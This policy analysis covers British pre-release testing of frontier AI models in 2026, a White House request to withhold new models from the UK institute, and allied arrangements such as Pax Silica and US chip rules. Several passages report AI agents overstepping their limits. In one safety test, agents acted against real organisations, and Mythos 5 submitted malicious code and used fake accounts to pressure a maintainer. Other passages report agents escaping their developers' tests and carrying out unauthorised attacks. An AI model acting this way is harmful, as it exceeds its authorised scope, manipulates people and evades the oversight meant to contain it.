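The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, and it has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Jimmy Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary because it counts the cost as research spending.

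Pre-release access lets the institute's staff test a model while the developer can still change it. They often get more access than any customer would. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave them versions of its systems without the usual refusals and let them read the reasoning of its misuse monitor. They found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI changed its products, filters and enforcement against misuse in response. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers models from several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

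This work carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute switches off some safety filters and gives a model access to the open internet to learn what it could do for an attacker. In July 2026 the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them AI agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The institute found no real-world harm and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

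British officials use the results to warn the country's network defenders. In April the institute published its tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. In those tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Two days later the government wrote to business leaders about the danger and how to respond.

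### The agreements behind the access

Developers give the institute access voluntarily. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In March an MP asked whether the three memoranda came with specific, measurable deliverables. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that they supported "industry cooperation" and referred to the published texts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

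Outsiders can't easily check how much access the developers provide. In January another MP asked Narayan whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release. He answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament).

The institute also has an April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart, CAISI, to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff, according to AISI. Later in 2024 the two bodies tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

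Britain therefore pays for skilled testing that developers use to fix their products, and it shares findings with the US government. In return, it learns early about upcoming AI systems.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but the September 2026 request came from a White House office, so a good working relationship between CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could not prevent it.

### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

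Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to selected American organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK AI Security Institute had not received it for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic gave no specific reason for leaving out the institute. Its launch announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on wider access (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). But Anthropic had treated British testers as a special case before. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations given Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster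 Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain got no exemption from the American suspension that month, but the institute was running Mythos 5 again by late July, while ENISA was still waiting for it.

The British government did not publicly criticise Anthropic. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release. Officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to the Financial Times. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports a related fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The Trump administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework, so British officials could not check what role, if any, it gave them.

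Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. Mint, relaying a Politico report, quotes him as saying that the institute's relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". On this view, the institute can miss an update without much harm as long as it tests the most significant advances.

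GPT-6 Astra turned out to be such a jump. On a difficult test that the institute published in December, it succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mythos 5.1 may have been a smaller step, as its name suggests, but the institute could not have known that without testing it.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had met Trump in New York that week and was promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

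Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Other accounts of Politico's story refer only to new models in general.

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A new model may find unpatched flaws in American networks, and each additional group with access could leak the model or its findings. Trump's June executive order had set out a similar sequence, giving the US government up to 30 days of access before "other trusted partners". The September request in effect put Britain among those partners, although British testers had previously worked alongside American ones.

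The official's stated reason was "because they're American companies", not the July incident, in which the institute's safeguards failed to contain the agents. That failure could have strengthened the American case, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also escaped from the companies' own tests that summer.

The stated reason justifies a short head start better than an open-ended one. British networks run much of the same software as American ones, so British defenders would have to wait for information about flaws that also threatened them. American agencies would meanwhile lose whatever the British testers might have found. The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had finished their own tests first in each case.

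The British government played down the effect and said it was working closely with Washington. According to Business Standard, it also said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone". At the United Nations, Burnham called for a single set of global principles and standards, which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme".

Independent commentators had already drawn harsher conclusions from the institute's loss of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute had more capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, a British-led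 network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

### What a delay costs

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after 63 days, and Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 84 days. At that pace a month's delay matters. Suppose that a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch and the US government keeps it to itself for all 30. The British institute then receives it on launch day. If its tests take three weeks, its results arrive when the model has already used up between a quarter and a third of its time as the newest version:

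21 ÷ 84 = 25%
21 ÷ 63 ≈ 33%

The developer also has to repair any weakness after customers, and possibly attackers, have started using the model. The British government wants to avoid this. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the aim as finding and fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems "before they are widely used".

The actual delay for Mythos 5.1 was longer. News of the American reversal came on 11 October, 40 days after the launch, and Anthropic had the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, in use by 1 December at the latest. Even if the institute had received Mythos 5.1 on 11 October, it would have missed at least 40 of the model's 91 days as the newest Mythos, or 44%.

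Testing a model after its release is still worthwhile. In October, four months after Mythos 5 was released, the institute published a study of why the model had misbehaved, and Anthropic published its own analysis. When a model goes on general sale, the institute can use it as a customer, though only with the public safeguards in place. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations.

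When the institute can't test one model, it is also harder to prepare for the next. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its December test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Evaluators who have not seen the latest models are more likely to spend months building a test that is already too easy.

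### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its request after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026) summarises the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* and says the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He said he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

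The public confirmation came from the British side, and the first reports included no comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reports also gave no terms, such as how long before launch the institute would receive a model or how much notice Britain would get of another change. It is unclear whether the United States still tests each model first.

The best evidence that access resumed is the Zero Energy test, which the institute published on 1 December. OpenAI says the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had to take over the research section of the simulated network without instructions on how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a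 cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Some newspapers reported just over five hours, which was evidently the time of a single fast run.

The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no human defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on digital security, warned them that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Early access had given the institute time to work on GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model had been on sale for about two weeks by the time of this public warning.

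The December results covered only OpenAI's models, so they do not show whether Anthropic has also resumed early access. The institute said it planned to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the institute test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, according to a British minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
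| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

### Expertise as leverage

Britain had little formal recourse when the White House intervened. Washington had imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic in June, but this time it only made a request, so there was no order to challenge in court. The developers were free to refuse, but Anthropic in particular had reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Britain lobbied instead, which worked because its ministers had access to American officials and the heads of the companies, but a smaller ally might have waited longer for testing to resume.

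The institute's expertise probably helped it regain access. Developers had fixed their products because of its findings, and American officials had run joint tests with it. It also had support in the industry. On the weekend of the reversal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation of AI.

But the institute was just as skilled in September, when the White House asked companies to bypass it. The United States also has its own testers at CAISI, who found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Washington would lose something by excluding the British institute but could manage without it, whereas the institute could not do its main job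 without American models. The institute's expertise gave Washington a reason to restore access but had not been enough to prevent the interruption.

Voluntary access could also tempt an evaluator to go easy on the companies that provide it. The institute's record is somewhat reassuring. On 28 September, four days after the report of the White House request, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release.

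Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Jimmy Farrell had proposed in April that Europe combine British technical skill with the European Union's enforcement powers. On 4 September, before the news about Mythos 5.1, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She was responding to an attack by OpenAI agents on the technology company Hugging Face.

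A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give the institute a stronger claim to test products such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI wants to sell there. It would have helped less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. A developer required by Britain to share a model but ordered by the United States to withhold it could also decide not to sell in Britain.

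Narayan's October plans were more limited. According to the Telegraph, he intended to tighten the rules for how critical infrastructure operators report AI-related security breaches. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that he also planned to argue that Britain should develop more of its own technology.

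## Pax Silica, the American export programme and the Gulf agreements

Britain regained its early access to American models by lobbying, and nobody published the terms. In other arrangements from 2025 and 2026, which have written terms, the United States offers its partners chips, investment or a place in its supply chains. In return, they agree to guard sensitive technology, limit their dealings with China or regulate AI lightly. None of the published intergovernmental texts gives a partner the right to use a particular frontier model.

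### Pax Silica's founding declaration

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure everything that AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chip factories and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, devised it. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank. By August 2026 the number of signatories had grown from seven to 25.

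The full text of the Pax Silica declaration appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. The signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technologies shaping the AI economy. A stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs, and an earlier paragraph lists "frontier foundation models" among them. This is the closest that any of these governments' texts comes to a commitment to provide access to models. But the signatories commit only to trying, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner. It also contains no notice period, complaints procedure or exit clause, so a signatory can stop cooperating at any time.

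The signatories have all made this promise to one another, so Japan has undertaken to try to share its chipmaking technology, and the United States its AI models. They also intend to coordinate how they enforce their technology controls and to cooperate on investment security. They seek to build only data centres and networks that are free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", a phrase that covers China without naming it.

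The Pax Silica declaration does not limit the US Commerce Department's power over exports. When the department suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models six months after the declaration, it made no exception for the six countries that had founded Pax Silica with the United States.

### The European signatures of June 2026

The European Union joined Pax Silica on 23 June, 11 days into that suspension. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, signed for the EU at the State Department. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the same day, according to XYZ's Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

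Some critics saw this as a surrender. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish version of an article from the French site Mediapart, describes the EU as Washington's technological periphery. But the suspension cannot have caused the decision to join, because XYZ reports that member states had already given provisional consent in early June. The Commission could still have delayed its signature until Washington restored the models, but there is no public sign that it tried.

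The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of Pax Silica. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", alongside new legislation to strengthen its chip industry. Helberg told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would help shape an American alternative to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. He argued that the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" could lead countries to invest in duplicate, inefficient projects. His criticism might extend to a European chip factory that the Commission would see as strengthening the EU's sovereignty.

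Two days after the EU signed, 35 countries endorsed a separate AI Opportunity Statement at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. ITIF describes expanding access to AI as one of the statement's aims. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) lists commitments that include innovation-friendly regulation, broad cooperation and support for private investment, but none to supply a model. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. They therefore made a concession that American developers wanted, while the newest American models were still unavailable to them.

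Helberg did not answer questions about the Anthropic restrictions at the summit, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A State Department representative said American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the United States had taken a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing its most advanced models, so that friends and partners would not come under attack. A staged release can protect allies this way, but the June order also took Mythos 5 away from allied defenders who were using it to find flaws.

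### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, all seven founders of Pax Silica signed another text in San Francisco, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) contains the State Department's version, which uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", throughout. A footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

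In the short operative part, the signatories declare a "common understanding" that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories affirm that "the safeguarding of these sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups.

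The definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to cover the weights of a frontier model, so a signatory agrees to help guard American models that it may not be allowed to use. Access appears only in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This is weaker than the December text, in which they promised to try to provide access.

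*Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, accurately calls Pax Silica a non-binding political declaration. The signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding export restrictions, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. Some reports made the declaration sound more demanding. Business Today, an Indian magazine, wrote that it commits signatories to strengthening safeguards against theft, but the text sets no standard for those safeguards.

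Any practical benefit will have to come from the five proposed working groups, which cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver in six months. Access to models is not the stated subject of any group, although the one on using AI in key sectors could take it up.

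Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project worth up to $50 million would use AI to check cargo and speed up trusted shipments, starting in Panama.

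Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco text within days, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News, citing the Financial Times. The Standard still reported ten signatories a week later. 凤凰网, also citing the Financial Times, reports that some EU members worried that the American terms were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology rules.

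Signing did not oblige a country to break with China. Within days, Australia agreed to hold an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore's prime minister spoke there about cooperating on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. The partners' limited commitments may partly explain why they received little.

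### A chip rule released the same day

On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department announced a new rule on chips. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Pax Silica belongs to the State Department, so good relations with Helberg gave a partner no formal role in the decision.

An interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can add other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau feared that buyers in these five countries would divert chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they or their suppliers report the transactions. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in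 Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can, even though Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica.

BIS also used the rule to limit what data centres everywhere may do with American chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. In H100s, the limit comes to:

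12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre that starts renting out that much power to a Chinese company needs authorisation even if it bought its chips years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Owning the hardware therefore protects an ally from a sudden shutdown but does not leave it free to choose its customers. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, suppliers must presume that it intends a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

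Washington had previously negotiated with individual partners, notably the Emirates, to limit Chinese involvement. The rule imposed one such limit on every data centre using the covered chips. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights, 18 months after the administration had stopped enforcing them.

### The American AI Exports Program

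President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. American companies assemble packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government helps them find and finance buyers abroad. Buyers get a complete system, and the United States gains customers who might otherwise have bought from China.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, announced additions to the American export programme at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. *Allies and partners*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists them (Scott and Pan, 2026). A "national champions" initiative will combine the products of a partner's leading AI companies with American ones. New financing will come through bodies such as the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank. A technology corps within the Peace Corps will send people to help partner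 countries use AI in public services.

These additions address two common objections: that American packages leave no room for local companies, and that poorer countries cannot afford them. They do less to address the fear of a cut-off, because a package that includes a local company can still depend on American chips and a hosted model. Eleven days before the June suspension, Scott and Pan warned that allies feared an American "kill switch" and urged Washington to plan with those allies how to keep services running in a crisis.

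A package can even deepen the dependence. If the Philippines bought its chips, cloud service and main model from one American consortium, it would have a single contract and point of contact, but one order from the American government could affect all three. A government that bought them separately could at least choose software that runs on other companies' models.

### The United Arab Emirates

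The Emirates have received more infrastructure through such an exchange than most partners. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners under the two governments' US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

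The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The American data centres belong to Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. These promises added to the security terms attached to Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42.

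Chips for the Gulf still need American export licences, so Washington can slow or stop the project by refusing them. The Emirates can respond by withholding investment, which makes this exchange more balanced than Pax Silica. But money already spent on data centres in Texas is hard to withdraw, while the Abu Dhabi campus will need new chips for as long as it operates.

Builders had finished little of the planned five-gigawatt campus by the autumn of 2026. The first phase is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which is expected to cost $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus's planned capacity, were due in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that this part was almost complete and quoted an executive who said that work had never stopped.

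War has complicated the Gulf projects, because an ally that hosts its own hardware also has to defend it. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials were now likely to spread the campus over several sites and were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was proceeding as planned.

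Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. His statement is a supplier's forecast and does not commit the American government. The June suspension also covered Emirati users of Anthropic's models, despite the Emirates' promises on China.

### OpenAI's agreements with countries

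OpenAI also negotiates directly with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, sorts these agreements into three types. He places Stargate UAE in the most ambitious type, which provides enough chips for a wide range of uses and perhaps for training models. Stargate UK is narrower, with the equivalent of 20,000 H100s for specific public-sector purposes. Other agreements mainly adapt OpenAI's software to local needs. OpenAI has also announced deals with Argentina and Germany.

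Even the most ambitious of these deals leaves the country dependent on OpenAI. A data centre in Abu Dhabi needs maintenance and a continued supply of models to stay useful, so Leicht doubts that such offers are "sovereign" in the way a country would want its food or energy supply to be.

The Emirates have since added more commercial agreements. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production, logistics and sales, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Abu Dhabi investment bodies made further agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and public administration. ADNOC hopes to cut the preparation of complex plans from months to hours, which would also make it harder for the company to do without the models.

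| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What it gives | Promise of models | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | A place in supply-chain projects | Coordinated controls and trusted networks | A promise to try | Any signatory, by ceasing to cooperate |
| San Francisco Declaration | A seat in planned working groups | Help in protecting technology and infrastructure | None | Any signatory, by ceasing to cooperate |
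| American AI Exports Program | Packages, financing and technical help | Business for American companies | Only what each contract provides | The supplier, under its contract; Washington, through export controls |
| US-UAE partnership | Chips and joint data centres | A break with China on AI, investment and security measures | None known | Either government; Washington can also refuse licences |
| OpenAI's country agreements | Computing power, software or both | Long-term business | By contract with OpenAI | The parties, under the contract; Washington, by order |

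### What importers and exporters want

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that allied governments should buy frontier AI because they cannot build it, and identifies three risks of doing so. First, a supplier can later raise prices or offer a weaker product, so the buyer needs software that works with several models. Second, a supplier can ration service when computing power is short. Buyers cannot stockpile AI answers as they would oil, so they need data centres in several places. Third, the exporting country can cut the buyer off. No affordable plan fully prevents this, but a government can run its most sensitive services on its own secure computers and keep a weaker allied developer in reserve.

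Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that secure access to models for their own use and set terms for companies' contracts. He considers ordinary subscriptions and hosted access too unstable for something so important, because young companies keep changing their prices and products.

AI developers want customers who will stay, and data centres help keep them because they are expensive and hard to repurpose, especially when filled with chips designed for the developer's own models. But the harder it is to switch suppliers, the less independent the customer becomes. Developers also have to decide how closely to work with Washington, because close ties can help them win contracts but can also make foreign buyers suspicious.

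Anthropic's dispute with the American administration did not protect its foreign customers in June, and may have contributed to the order against them. This is evidence against Leicht's suggestion that a developer on bad terms with the government might seem more trustworthy to wary foreign buyers, since such a developer is still under American jurisdiction.

Leicht also calls a cut-off a "nuclear option", because it would badly damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. That may be true of a long, general cut-off. The June order affected two new models for 18 days, and the EU joined an American technology coalition while the order was in force. A brief, selective suspension evidently harms Washington less than the comparison implies, and so is easier to use. Some of the damage may come later, if European governments act on their promises to buy less American technology.

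### Whether allies' leverage protected them in 2026

Leicht urges importers to offset their weakness by negotiating together and using their positions in "upstream and downstream bottlenecks" as bargaining power. Upstream bottlenecks are inputs that American AI companies cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. South Korea leads in advanced memory, Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, and Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips. Scott and Pan likewise list chip manufacturing, memory and critical minerals among the American weaknesses that allies can make up for.

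These positions did not protect access to models in June. The Commerce Department cut off users in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan along with everyone else, and it lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic. No ally is known to have threatened to withhold chipmaking machines or memory chips. Britain regained pre-release testing in October more through lobbying and its testers' expertise than through any control over the supply chain.

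The case that leverage protects access to chips is stronger. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were in the most favoured tier of the Diffusion Rule, and none was among the five countries that BIS added to its licence list in November. But BIS explained both choices by the risk of diversion, and the top tier also included countries without a comparable bottleneck, such as Ireland and New Zealand. Still, American officials have an obvious reason not to ration chips to countries whose factories or machines produce them.

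A threat to restrict lithography exports is badly suited to a dispute over access to hosted models. If the Dutch government blocked ASML's exports, chipmakers would keep using the machines they already had, so the shortage would reach American AI companies gradually, long after an ally had lost its models. The ban would also cost ASML sales and leave Europe with fewer chips, since European data centres buy from the same factories. Washington could reasonably doubt that any government would accept those losses to regain access to a chatbot, or even to a good tool for finding software flaws.

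Europe's leverage is also divided among its governments. A bank in Milan may need Mythos 5, but the Dutch government controls ASML's export licences. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power and makes it easier for the United States to manage. Japan and South Korea would have to join to strengthen the threat, and each might prefer a separate deal.

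Pax Silica could make it even harder for an ally to threaten to withhold supplies from the United States. Its members agree to make one another's supply chains more secure, and in San Francisco they stressed coordinated action against "economic coercion". They plainly had China in mind, but a Dutch minister who threatened to withhold lithography machines from the United States would have to explain why that was not coercion too.

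Leicht, however, wants allies to use their position during negotiations, before any cut-off, rather than impose a sudden embargo. No government is known to have followed this advice, so the events of 2026 do not refute it. The EU could have asked for a notice period or a right of appeal before it joined Pax Silica in June. In late November, the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were not yet listed among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, so they could still ask for either before signing.

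## Proposals for frontier AI built or run jointly by allies

In every arrangement described so far, an American agency or company decides who may use the model. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed four designs that would give allies a part in building or running advanced models. Under the most modest, allies would borrow time on American government supercomputers, and under the most ambitious, they would build a rival to OpenAI against Washington's wishes.

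### Genesis and the AUKUS partners

President Trump set up the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It links the US Energy Department's supercomputers into a single platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, points out that the executive order sets detailed terms for American companies but offers foreign partners only one sentence about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

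Sofi, an AI governance researcher, wants Congress to make the department extend its Cooperative Research and Development Agreements to Australia and Britain. American companies work with the department under these contracts, which settle who owns the results and how the parties protect them. Allied governments would get a similar contract. Australia and Britain both belong to AUKUS, a defence pact with the United States whose second part, Pillar II, covers quantum computing, autonomous vehicles and military AI.

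If the Australian navy wanted to train a model to recognise submarines from its sonar recordings, the work would count as an agreed defence priority, so it would have approval in advance. Officials would review more exploratory research case by case and notify Congress of very large allocations of computing time. Australia would own a model trained on its own defence data, and technical safeguards would stop the United States from using it alone.

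Australia's ownership would have limits. Sofi says Canberra alone would decide whether to transfer the model, but he also accepts that American arms-export rules would apply to it and that the contract would prohibit transfers to third parties. Australia could therefore run the model on its own submarines but would probably need American permission to give it to Japan.

Each ally would have a separate agreement with Washington, and joint projects would follow shared AUKUS rules. No country would have a vote, and the contracts would contain termination clauses. If Washington ended Australia's contract, Australia could keep using any finished model it had copied to its own computers, but would lose the machines it needed to train the next version.

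Sofi gives no price or timetable. The scheme would use existing supercomputers, and he compares it with Britain's plan for a similar machine by 2027, which will take years and cost billions. The obstacles he lists are mostly administrative. For example, the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so both would have to vet every researcher. He also concedes that recent disruptions to intelligence-sharing give Australians reason to doubt that their data would stay theirs.

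The proposal would help allied defence laboratories, but would not give a British hospital or bank any right to use Claude or GPT.

### Belfield's American-led partnership

The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and proposes that allies help build the frontier models. The US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies would pool their money in one public-private partnership. He bases the idea on the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which the size of each ally's financial contribution affected how much technology it received and how soon. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

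The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, since companies have already ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster, trains a frontier model and gives members access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster and a new model every one to two years.
4. The remaining private and national projects join.
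5. The partnership shares some information with rivals such as China, to reassure them, but does not admit them.

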